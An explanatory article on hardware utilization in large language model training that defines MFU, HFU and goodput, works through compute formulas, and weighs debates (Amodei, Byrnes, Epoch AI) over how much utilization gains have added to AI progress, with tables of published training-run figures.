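# How much hardware utilization gains have added to AI progress

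## What hardware utilization is and where it enters training compute

In AI training, hardware utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the calculations a model needs. Companies train large models on accelerators, chips that specialise in matrix arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each chip's specification sheet lists its peak speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. Training runs fall short of that peak, commonly by half or more. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends assuming 30% of peak for large language models.

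Engineers who raise utilization from 30% to 45% get 50% more arithmetic out of the same chips in the same time, without buying hardware or finding new ideas about how models learn. Accounts of AI progress usually divide it between more computing power and better algorithms, and this kind of gain does not fit neatly into either category.

### What a training step does on a chip

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chip multiplies the numbers that represent each token by one matrix of parameters after another to produce a prediction. The backward pass then works through the same matrices in reverse order to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction's error. Finally,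 an optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an A×B matrix by a B×C matrix takes 2·A·B·C FLOP, according to *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for the open training library MaxText. Everything else (normalization, activation functions, the optimizer's update) needs very few operations but still takes time.

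The peak figure assumes that a chip's matrix units start new work on every clock cycle, which a training run would have to sustain for weeks. Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* derives the figure for NVIDIA's H100. The chip has 528 tensor cores, its units for matrix arithmetic, and each performs 1,024 FLOP per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that gives 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* divides the time a chip actually spends into arithmetic, memory transfers and overhead. In a cluster, chips also spend time waiting for one another.

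Memory is the hardest of these limits to overcome. Parameters and intermediate results are stored in the accelerator's main memory, and the chip must fetch them before it can compute. An H100 moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can do about 295 FLOP in the time one byte takes to arrive (ttsugriy, *Thinking in Bandwidth*). Doubling every number in a BF16 array needs one operation for every four bytes moved (two in, two out). Even at full memory speed, the chip does only 0.8 TFLOP/s on this task, less than a thousandth of its peak, and a chip with faster arithmetic would finish no sooner. Memory limits large matrix multiplications much less because the chip uses each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices of side 4,096 takes about 1,365 FLOP per byte if each matrix moves only once. With a side of 512, the ratio drops to 171, below 295, so memory is the limit again.

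*ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software written by AI agents, also shows that normalization, activations and the optimizer take measurable time despite accounting for a negligible share of the FLOP, because memory speed limits how fast they run.

Large models also need many chips that depend on one another. When several copies of a model train on different text, they must pool their results before the parameters can change. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues at NVIDIA found that a step of a 530-billion-parameter model took 37.83 seconds for one copy on 280 GPUs and 39.15 seconds for eight copies on 2,240, only about 3.5% longer. Splitting a single model across chips can lower utilization more, partly because it cuts the matrices into smaller pieces that the chips process less efficiently.

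The remaining loss is idle time between kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on the chip. A processor outside the accelerator has to dispatch each kernel, and if the kernels are short, the accelerator finishes one before the next arrives. The course slides *Scaling on GPUs* list Python dispatch, kernel launches and framework costs as sources of this loss.

### Model FLOPs utilization

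Google introduced the usual measure of all this in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the observed throughput in tokens per second divided by the throughput the same system would reach at 100% of peak, as Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* puts it. Written out:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak throughput

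FLOP per token = 6N + 12·L·H·Q·T

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) restates the PaLM formula, in which N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the dimension of each head, and T the number of tokens in each sequence. Peak throughput is the combined figure for all the chips in the run.

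Both terms come from counting multiplications and additions. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one of each per token, which makes 2N. The backward pass adds 4N because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. The other term covers attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on the rest of the sequence. Attention's FLOP count depends on the sequence length, so it can't be calculated from the parameter count alone. In each head, the chip compares a token's vector with T others (2·Q·T FLOP) and then takes a weighted sum of T vectors (another 2·Q·T). Including the backward pass triples this to 12·Q·T per head, and each of the L layers has H heads.

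Take a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, 96 heads of dimension 128 and a sequence of 2,048 tokens:

- 6N = 6 × 175 billion = 1.05 × 10¹² FLOP
- 12·L·H·Q·T = 12 × 96 × 96 × 128 × 2,048 = 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP
- total ≈ 1.08 × 10¹² FLOP per token

An NVIDIA A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats. At 40% utilization, it does 124.8 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. Dividing that by the FLOP per token gives about 116 tokens a second, compared with 289 at peak. Korthikanti and colleagues count the operations of this architecture one matrix at a time, and their formula gives a total within 0.3% of the FLOP per token used here.

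Outsiders can also run the calculation backwards to find a training run's utilization. They need only the model's architecture, the training speed and the type of chip. For example, Meta reported a training speed of about 380 tokens per second per A100 for its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, from which Hagemann and colleagues derived an MFU of about 49%.

Two conventions can change the reported MFU even if the hardware runs as before. One is how to count the FLOP per token. A model that predicts the next token uses only the tokens before it, so half of the attention comparisons are unnecessary. MaxText used to count them all and now counts half. By its estimate, attention makes up about 10% of the arithmetic at a sequence length of 8,000 tokens and about 90% at 128,000, so the change lowers the reported MFU by less than a tenth at the shorter length and nearly halves it at the longer one.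 Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both count this way. The Beam report also leaves out the attention term because it came to only about 2% of the total.

The other convention is the choice of peak speed, which differs by number format. The A100's peak is 19.5 TFLOP/s in the 32-bit format FP32 and 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, according to the table in Oumi, an open training library. Dividing an observed speed by the wrong peak therefore puts utilization off by a factor of 16. Some teams deliberately divide by the BF16 peak even when they train in a 4-bit format, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does. The ratio then tracks training speed and no longer measures how busy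 the 4-bit units are.

### Neighbouring measures

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) has the same denominator as MFU but counts every operation the chip executes. The two differ mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but these often do not fit in memory, so many training programs discard them and recompute them later. This repeated work counts towards HFU but not MFU.

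The NVIDIA tests show how far HFU can mislead. Korthikanti and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter architecture on 64 A100s. A step took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation and 13.75 seconds with their method, which repeats only a small, computationally light part of the work. They report 51.4% MFU and 52.8% HFU for the faster version. They report neither figure for the slower one, but their formula gives it an MFU of about 39%. Full recomputation adds a forward pass, which increases the arithmetic by a third, so its HFU is about 52%. The two versions therefore have nearly the same HFU, although one trains 32% faster. Google used the inverse of the same ratio to remove recomputation from older benchmark results, multiplying them by 0.75.

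Goodput takes in losses that occur outside the training step. Machines fail, jobs restart, and chips sit idle until enough of them are free. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time or capacity that ends up as useful training progress after all this. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google gave it a precise form in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), as a product:

ML productivity goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

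Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time during which a job has all the chips it needs at once. Runtime goodput is the share of that time that produces saved progress. Training programs periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and work done between the last checkpoint and a failure does not count. Program goodput is the time the model's arithmetic would take at peak speed divided by the time it takes in practice, which is nearly the same as MFU. If a job has its chips 95% of the time, turns 90% of that time into saved progress and runs at 40% of peak speed, the product of the three is 34%.

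Published MFU figures often cover only the periods when training runs steadily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining. The average over all executed steps was 18%, because the model ran slowly after each restart. Both figures exclude the hours when nothing ran, so a company that repairs its clusters faster can train more in a month even if its steady-state MFU stays the same.

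The percentage that monitoring tools display as "GPU utilization" has little to do with arithmetic. Chiao (2023), in *Understanding NVIDIA GPU Performance*, traces it to a header file of NVIDIA's monitoring library, which defines it as the share of the last sampling period (a second or less) during which at least one kernel was running, regardless of how much of the chip the kernel used. According to an NVIDIA slide deck, a single thread that runs without a break produces a reading of 100% while only about 1% of the chip's processors are active. Trainy, a vendor of cluster software, describes real workloads in which GPUs showed 100% while delivering about 20% of their theoretical maximum. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that work that waits on memory has this effect, because a kernel that is fetching data still counts as running.

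Since October 2022, NVIDIA has offered finer counters for H100-generation and later chips. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the occupancy of the chip's processors among them. These counters are better diagnostics, but they still measure activity, which includes recomputation. One cannot use a cluster's reported 95% utilization to calculate training compute without knowing which of these measures it refers to.

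### From utilization to training compute

Training compute is the number of FLOP that go into training a model, and analysts reach it by two routes. They can count operations, which for most language models means 6 × parameters × tokens. Or they can start from the hardware, with the identity that Epoch AI sets out:

training compute = chips × time × peak throughput in the format used × utilization

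EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* sets the hardware's actual throughput multiplied by time equal to six times parameters times tokens. The two sides agree only if utilization means MFU averaged over all the time entered, including stoppages. Using HFU instead would make the hardware side count repeated work as extra training.

Suppose 1,000 A100s run for 90 days at 40% utilization. The identity gives 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the 175-billion-parameter model above on about 900 billion tokens. If better software raises utilization to 50%, the developer can train the same model on the same text in 72 days. Training compute stays the same, but the run is shorter and less expensive. Alternatively, the developer can use the chips for the full 90 days and reach 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The software increases training compute only in this second case. Counting operations measures the larger run correctly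 but doesn't show whether the increase came from better software or from 250 more chips.

Better algorithms enter through a further factor. Epoch AI, in a post from its Gradient Updates newsletter, describes the common definition:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is how many times more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same capability. If a new method needs a third of the FLOP, the gain is 3, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older one.

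Since everything here multiplies, the logarithms add:

ln(effective compute) = ln(chips) + ln(time) + ln(peak throughput) + ln(utilization) + ln(algorithmic gain)

Logarithmic growth rates add in the same way, so an analyst can split the growth of effective compute over a period into one contribution per factor. Utilization is the only factor with a hard ceiling. A developer at 40% of peak could gain at most a factor of 2.5, which would require an impossible 100% utilization and would amount to 20% a year over five years.

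The sum is correct only if it counts each gain once. Suppose new kernels raise utilization from 30% to 45%, a factor of 1.5, or 0.41 in natural logarithms. An analyst who works from chip-time and measured utilization enters 0.41 under utilization. The analyst then takes the algorithmic gain from a study of how many GPU-hours are needed to reach a fixed test score. Faster kernels reduce GPU-hours, so that estimate already includes the same 0.41. The total comes to 0.81, and effective compute appears to have grown by a factor of 2.25 when the real factor was 1.5. A study that measured the algorithmic gain in FLOP would have avoided the error, because the new kernels don't change the FLOP per token.

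The gain can also be left out entirely. If the analyst assumes 30% utilization for every run and measures algorithmic gain in FLOP, the sum omits the 0.41, and the compute estimate for the newer run is a third too low.

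## Three views of how much utilization gains have added

People who write about AI progress disagree about which of these errors is most common. Some think the usual studies leave out large gains from running models more efficiently on their chips. Others object that utilization has a ceiling and that most of the engineering goes into repairing losses. Another objection is that the figures for compute and hardware already include whatever gain there was. These two objections are compatible, and one writer, Steven Byrnes, makes both.

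### Large gains that the usual studies miss

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured algorithmic progress in image classification. They re-implemented and trained 15 well-known classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2020, halving about every 16 months. That is a gain of 2^(12/16), or about 1.68x, a year.

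In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used a different method and got a faster rate. They fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months). They suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low bar by later standards, which makes algorithmic progress look slower because early models can reach it with somewhat more compute. The second is "software-for-hardware", their term for programs that let a model make good use of a chip. Their examples include cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's libraries of tuned routines for operations such as matrix multiplication and convolution; DeepSpeed, a library for large-scale training; and Triton, a language and compiler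 for writing GPU kernels.

Retraining hides this kind of progress because anyone who retrains a 2012 network in 2020 will normally use 2020 libraries. Suppose the old network took 100 GPU-hours when it was new and takes 40 on the same GPU with 2020 software, while a network designed in 2020 reaches the same accuracy in 10. A researcher who runs both in 2020 finds a gain of 4x. Comparing the new network with the original 100 GPU-hours gives 10x, and the extra factor of 2.5 comes from better libraries. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that retraining may therefore understate total software progress, which is partly why they excluded re-implementations from their own dataset.

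They call the missing part potentially substantial but don't estimate its size. They also measure compute in FLOP, which a faster library doesn't change, so it isn't clear that their method captures the gain either.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader claim in January 2025 in response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model had come close to American models at a lower training cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he describes innovations as shifts in the curve that relates money spent on training to what a model can do. A "compute multiplier" of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The multiplier can come from a change to the model's architecture or just from software that makes better use of the chips. He says newer chips shift the curve too. He also says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers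 of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and once in a while one of about 10x.

Amodei also cites a 2020 paper from his team for an annual rate of 1.68x, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving implies. He says this figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He thinks progress has probably sped up since then and guesses that the current rate is about 4x a year. Over seven years, 1.68x a year compounds to 38x, and 4x a year to about 16,000x.

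Amodei does not break that gap down, so utilization's share is unclear. The two annual rates differ by a factor of 2.4, which includes better chips, better use of chips and any acceleration in algorithms. Byrnes quotes an Epoch AI estimate that arithmetic per dollar improves by 30% a year. Dividing by that improvement leaves about 1.8x a year for utilization and faster algorithmic progress together.

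DeepSeek-V3 is Amodei's main example. He credits the company with real innovations, "mostly focused on engineering efficiency", including better management of the key-value cache, the memory in which a model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. It also made more extreme use of mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. He still considers the model's low cost normal. If costs fall 4x a year and V3 is about 2x behind the American models on the curve, a training cost 8x below that of American models from a year earlier would be on trend. The example also shows that his category is broad. A study that counts operations would include the gain from mixture of experts, which cuts the FLOP per token, but not the gain from a kernel that runs the same operations faster.

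The gains are also unlikely to show up as lower training budgets. Like the developer who keeps the chips for the full 90 days, companies in Amodei's account put all the savings into smarter models because these are worth so much, and spending rises as a result.

Hans Gundlach, who has led experiments on algorithmic progress at MIT FutureTech, agrees that operations are an incomplete measure. He writes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that people ultimately care about training time, energy and cost, and that a developer can cut all three without cutting FLOP. Unlike the holders of this view, he thinks such gains have been minor in recent years.

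### A ceiling, and constant losses to repair

In February 2026, Byrnes, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, published *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He calls himself "not remotely an expert" on the subject and says he has never trained a language model. He sorts innovations into five groups. One of them, "optimizations", covers work specific to a particular hardware configuration and training setup, such as parallelization, quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) and FlashAttention, a fused kernel for attention. Byrnes agrees with Amodei that such work matters as much for cost as a reduction in FLOP, but disagrees with him about how long the gains can continue.

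Utilization can't exceed 100%, and a number format can't use less than one bit. Byrnes concludes from these limits that optimizations cannot deliver 10x after two years, 100x after four and 1,000x after six. A typical developer, at 30% of peak, could gain at most 3.3x from utilization. Going from 16 bits to one would add at most 16x, if speed doubled each time the number of bits halved. The two gains multiply to 53x, but no developer could get near that, since a chip never runs at full peak for weeks and a model with one-bit arithmetic throughout would probably train badly. If optimizations alone supplied 4x a year, they would reach even that limit in less than three years.

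He also argues that utilization tends to fall by itself, because faster chips and larger clusters create new losses. On an H100, for example, memory speed limits the multiplication of two 512-by-512 matrices to at most 58% of peak arithmetic speed. A successor with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory speed would reach at most 29%. The multiplication would take just as long, and engineers would have to do twice as much arithmetic per byte moved from memory to get back to 58%.

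Byrnes compares maintaining utilization to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, in which one has to run to stay in the same place. As a company's models grow, it takes engineering work to keep utilization from falling. An outside observer who sees utilization stay at about X% from one year to the next would miss that work and conclude that the company's compute grew quickly and its algorithms did not improve.

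He gets much larger numbers when he holds the hardware and the training setup fixed. He thinks later optimizations might yield as much as a 20x gain over an early, careless implementation. Many months on, when the easy improvements are gone, the remaining ones might still yield 3x. Both figures are guesses, and he supports them only with examples. FlashAttention apparently made some training setups 3x faster and sped up others by less. In 2024, entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, their software framework.

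Byrnes separated these two comparisons in response to comments on his post. In an earlier version, he had estimated gains of "up to 20x" from optimizations, and one commenter argued that the figure should be about 2x. The commenter listed five published systems from 2019 to 2025 with utilization between 30% and 55%, and argued that most optimization work at scale was only keeping up with the growing overhead of communication between chips. The commenter said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the comment, with many human revisions. Byrnes accepted the point about flat utilization and rewrote the section. However, flat utilization across changing clusters does not contradict his 20x figure, because that figure assumes that the cluster stays the same.

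The commenter also warned against multiplying individual speedups together. FlashAttention's 3x applies only to attention, which is one part of a training step. If attention takes 30% of the step, making it 3x faster cuts the whole step from 100 units of time to 80, a 1.25x speedup. The time saved by improving a different part of the step adds to this saving. Multiplying the headline speedups of every new kernel would therefore greatly overstate the total gain.

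Another reader doubted, with low confidence, that the gain was even 10x. Most of a language model's work is large matrix multiplications that already run fairly efficiently, and this reader thought utilization falls with each new generation of GPUs. GPT-2, the 2019 model that people often take as the starting point, ran on Google's TPUs. The reader said TPUs reach about 95% of peak on a pure matrix multiplication, compared with about 60% for GPUs, which leaves less room for gains since then. The reader allowed that GPT-2's original training might have been inefficient enough in other ways for 10x to be possible.

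Byrnes then uses the ceiling to argue against Amodei's figure of 4x a year. He reads Amodei's essay as implying a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years, since three of the "very large" 10x multipliers would already make 1,000x. Commenters objected that Amodei had given 4x as the rate in 2025 and had not said it held for all seven years. Byrnes changed his wording slightly but kept his conclusion, arguing that easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. One commenter replied that the number of researchers has grown and that AI systems may have begun to help them. Another reader had assumed that compute multipliers included better training data. Byrnes doubts this because the passage in Amodei's essay describes architecture and hardware efficiency and doesn't mention data.

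The ceiling limits how much of the 3,000x can come from utilization, though it does not by itself refute the figure. A rise from 20% to 60% would be a factor of 3, about a seventh of 3,000x on a logarithmic scale. Apart from the Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all language models) and the correction of its main settings, Byrnes attributes less than 10x to improvements in the learning algorithm since 2018. That leaves a factor of at least 300 for better data, longer texts and optimizations together. He says he is confused about how Amodei would account for this factor, and suspects that part of the answer is double counting.

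He is interested here in an older dispute, not in forecasting language models. The dispute is over whether people in machine learning quickly come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, or whether many thousands of person-years of improvements remain to be found. He thinks the history of language models favours the first view, though he does not regard it as strong evidence.

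### Gains that compute and hardware figures already contain

In one of Byrnes's two hypothetical examples of double counting, Anthropic trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, which lower utilization to 40%. Engineers then write better software and bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5x compute multiplier, but Byrnes would count it as "more compute", because the cluster grew and utilization only returned to where it began.

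Suppose the company had doubled its chips and its engineers had kept utilization at 60%. Its run would be twice as large, measured in FLOP. Without the engineers' work, utilization would have been 40% and the run only 1.33 times as large, so they contributed a factor of 1.5. The 2x already includes that factor, so an analyst who multiplies it by an "algorithmic" gain of 1.5x counts the engineering twice and wrongly gets 3x. An analyst may list the engineering separately, provided that the entry for the larger cluster is 1.33x, since 1.33 × 1.5 = 2. Published figures for training compute do not separate the two factors.

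His other example is a new chip that supports a cheaper number format. Researchers have to adapt the training method to use the format without losing much quality, and doing so cuts training costs by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might count this as algorithmic progress, but to an outsider it looks like better hardware, because the company switched to chips with a higher peak speed per dollar. Adding estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress together could therefore count the gain twice.

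In such a case, measured utilization can even fall. Suppose the new format doubles the chip's peak speed at the same hourly price, but training gets only 1.3x faster. A company that ran at 40% of the old peak now runs at 26% of the new one. The improvement appears as higher peak throughput and lower MFU, so an analyst who tracked only MFU would think the engineers had done worse.

Several readers of the post supported this part of the argument. One pointed out that quantization advances together with the hardware, so a GPU from 2018 is of little use for running a model in 8-bit numbers. Another wrote that every new chip needs some re-optimization, partly because engineers have to learn to use its new features, which makes it very hard to separate hardware progress from software progress. The lower-precision format needed both the chip designers and the people who adapted the training method,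 so how to divide the 1.3x between them is a matter of convention.

The usual way of estimating training compute has a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute by counting operations because most papers in their dataset did not report it. With this method, any extra training that better kernels make possible is recorded simply as more compute.

Analysts can leave utilization out when explaining why training compute has grown, with little loss of accuracy. Epoch AI divided the growth of frontier training runs since 2018, about 4x to 5x a year, among larger clusters, faster chips and longer training. It omitted utilization because the trend was slight, about 1.1x a year or 7% of the growth, though it had estimates for only 22 models. Compute totals that come from counting operations still include the utilization gain.

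Amodei has a partial defence against the charge of double counting. His multipliers refer to dollars, which pay for everything needed to produce a model, including the chips. Multiplying them by the growth in spending would correctly count the more efficient number format once. The error appears when someone multiplies his 4x a year by growth in FLOP, which already reflects the better chips. The example of the larger cluster is harder to defend. Spending and the size of the training run both doubled, so the company got the same training per dollar as before. Applying a 1.5x multiplier overstates the result whether the analyst starts from dollars or FLOP, unless the calculation also includes the loss that the expansion caused.

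### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between the estimates of 20x, 3x and 2x comes from different baselines. A gain of 20x assumes a careless first attempt, and few developers would start a costly training run from one. Gundlach attributes only about 1.1x of the NanoGPT speedrun's gains between 2024 and 2026 to anything other than fewer FLOP, but the contest began with software that programmers had already optimized heavily. For 2019 to 2024 he estimates a residual of roughly 2.25x, but the data are so noisy that the true figure could be negligible or reasonably large. Estimates of algorithmic gains in the narrower sense also depend on the baseline. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that progress over successive models can look exponential against one reference algorithm and be zero against another.

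Utilization figures from published training runs could settle part of the dispute. If utilization had risen steeply, Byrnes's Red Queen account would describe events poorly. If it has stayed roughly level, as the list in the comments suggests, it has contributed little net growth, and a forecaster who extrapolates past compute can nearly ignore it. The engineering may still have been valuable, because utilization might have collapsed without it. Measuring how much the engineering added would require running the same model on the same chips with and without it.

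It is hard to estimate how much progress there would have been without this engineering, because developers would have done something else. Byrnes mentions an extreme case. The original Transformer could handle long texts in principle, but beyond a fairly short length its memory use would have pushed utilization almost to zero. Newer forms of attention, beginning with one from 2019 that stores much less per token, made long texts practical. If they raised utilization on such texts from 1% to 40%, the nominal gain would be 40x, but the realistic alternative to training at 1% was a model that read shorter texts. The two models would differ in capability, and there is no obvious way to express that difference in FLOP. Gundlach similarly argues that much of the value of parallelism and FlashAttention comes from making larger models possible at all, and a smaller part from their direct effect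 on cost.

The choice of measure matters even when everyone agrees on what happened. The table compares the kernel example from the discussion of effective compute, Byrnes's two cases with the numbers used above, and an architecture that needs half as much arithmetic. The figures are based on a constant hourly price per chip.

| Change | MFU | FLOP for a fixed result | Cost of a fixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
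| Faster kernels on the same chips | rises from 30% to 45% | unchanged | falls by a third |
| Larger cluster, with the lost utilization restored | 60% before and after | unchanged | unchanged |
| New chip with a cheaper number format | falls from 40% to 26% | unchanged | falls by 23% |
| Architecture that needs half the arithmetic | unchanged | halves | halves |

Studies that measure algorithmic progress in FLOP capture only the last row. A study of costs would also capture the effects of the kernels and the new chip, but researchers could not distinguish these effects from those of a better architecture without further information.

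Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10x a year for software progress, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. It treats Amodei's 4x estimate as support for a rate of several times a year, but the two estimates measure different things. Epoch's rate measures savings in training compute, so it excludes faster kernels and better chips, both of which Amodei's estimate includes.

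## How far utilization has risen in published training runs

Utilization in published training runs of large language models roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, and the published figures have not risen since. The runs differ in so many ways that gaps of a few percentage points mean little, but another doubling would have been noticeable.

### From GPT-3 to PaLM

The PaLM paper used MFU to compare PaLM with earlier models. According to Google's summary of the comparison, GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, reached 21% of peak on NVIDIA's V100 chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model of about 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and NVIDIA, reached 30% on 2,240 A100s. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, reached 32% on 4,096 TPU v3 chips. PaLM, published in April 2022, reached 46% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips.

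Utilization rose from 21% to 46% in just under two years, a factor of 2.2, or about 1.5x a year. At that pace, it would have reached 100% in another two years.

Better software accounts for only part of the 2.2x, because the chips were different and PaLM's layers were easier to run efficiently. A standard Transformer layer computes attention first and then passes the result through a feedforward network, while PaLM computes the two side by side. Google warns that PaLM's figure is not directly comparable with the others for this reason. When Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *MegaScale*, later switched a 175-billion-parameter model to the side-by-side layout on 256 GPUs, MFU rose from 47.7% to 52.3%, a factor of 1.1. If PaLM gained as much from the layout, the rise from GPT-3 would have been closer to 2x without it. Google also got 44% to 56% from ordinary GPT models on the same type of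 chip, though only on clusters of up to 2,048 chips and with synthetic text.

### After PaLM

Hagemann and colleagues calculated from training speed that Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (2023) reached an MFU of 49%, slightly above PaLM's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives lower figures for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept each training step at 16 million tokens, so with twice as many GPUs, each group of GPUs processed half as much text between exchanges of results. Late in training, Meta lengthened the sequences from 8,192 tokens to 131,072, and MFU fell to 38%.

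The highest published utilization for a cluster of more than 10,000 chips is 55%. Jiang and colleagues report that ByteDance's training system reached it in a benchmark, running a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs of the A100's generation. In production, ByteDance used the system to train a larger proprietary model for several weeks, with over 100 restarts, but the 55% figure is not from that run.

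Since 2025, most of the figures for large runs have come from mixture-of-experts models, and they are lower. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which trained on 32,000 GPUs in FP8, an 8-bit format. Meta calls the utilization high but gives no percentage. If the GPUs were H100s, this speed is 39% of their 16-bit peak but only 20% of their FP8 peak, which is double the 16-bit one. Llama 3 had reached 380 to 430 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16, a 16-bit format, so in this case FP8 did not increase the useful arithmetic each GPU did per second.

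In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at 35% utilization. Their total useful speed was a little over 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, compared with 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in ByteDance's benchmark on the same number of GPUs, so each chip did nearly as much useful work in the newer run. Most of the difference between 35% and ByteDance's 55% comes from the newer chips' higher peak speed, against which utilization is measured.

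Utilization can vary widely even between training runs from about the same time on the same type of GPU, as two smaller projects on H100s show. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports 56% utilization on 128 GPUs. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish language models for legal text, reports median utilization of 19% to 21% on up to 400 GPUs. Utilization in the first project was at least 2.7 times as high as in the second, a larger difference than the increase from GPT-3 to PaLM.

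| Run | Published | Chips | Peak used | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 16-bit | 21% | Google |
| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 16-bit | 32% | Google |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 30% | Google |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | Google |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 16-bit | 49% | Hagemann and colleagues |
| MegaScale benchmark | 2024 | 12,288 of the A100 generation | 16-bit | 55% | Jiang and colleagues |
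| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (trained in FP8) | 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | 16-bit | 39%, if H100s | speed from Meta |
| Deep Ignorance | 2025 | 128 H100 | 16-bit | 56% | *Deep Ignorance* |
| Mecellem | 2026 | up to 400 H100 | 16-bit | 19–21% | *Mecellem Models* |
| BaGuaLu-2 | 2026 | 12,288 GPUs | — | 35% | Zhai and colleagues |
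| Beam, steady pretraining | 2026 | B300 | 16-bit | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The room for a further rise is also smaller than the gap to 100%. *Deep Ignorance* compares its speed with 794.5 TFLOP/s, the most an H100 has achieved on matrix multiplication alone. That is 80% of the specification, well above the 60% that one of Byrnes's readers assumed for GPUs. The run reached 70% of this practical ceiling, and a developer at 40% of the official peak could at most double its utilization.

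### Epoch AI's estimate of the trend

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. It estimated a constant yearly growth rate for each factor by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the values over time, and repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to get an interval. The median rates were 1.41x a year for chip speed, 1.69x for the number of chips and 1.53x for training length.

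The utilization trend of 1.1x a year, from just 22 models, has a 90% interval from 1.0x to 1.2x. Its share of the growth follows from the logarithms of the rates:

ln 1.1 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.1) = 0.095 / 1.39 ≈ 7%

The interval for the share runs from 0% to 12%. Utilization growth of 1.1x a year compounds to about 1.8x over six years. Training compute grows about 5,000-fold in the same time at the 4.2x annual rate Epoch found.

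Even this slight trend may owe a lot to the earliest runs. In the table, utilization grew 1.17x a year from GPT-3 to Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, but fell a little between PaLM and Llama 3. Each comparison uses only two runs, so they are weaker evidence than Epoch's fit, but they show that the rise may have ended in 2022. A forecast that extends the 1.1x trend into the late 2020s assumes that the rise will continue.

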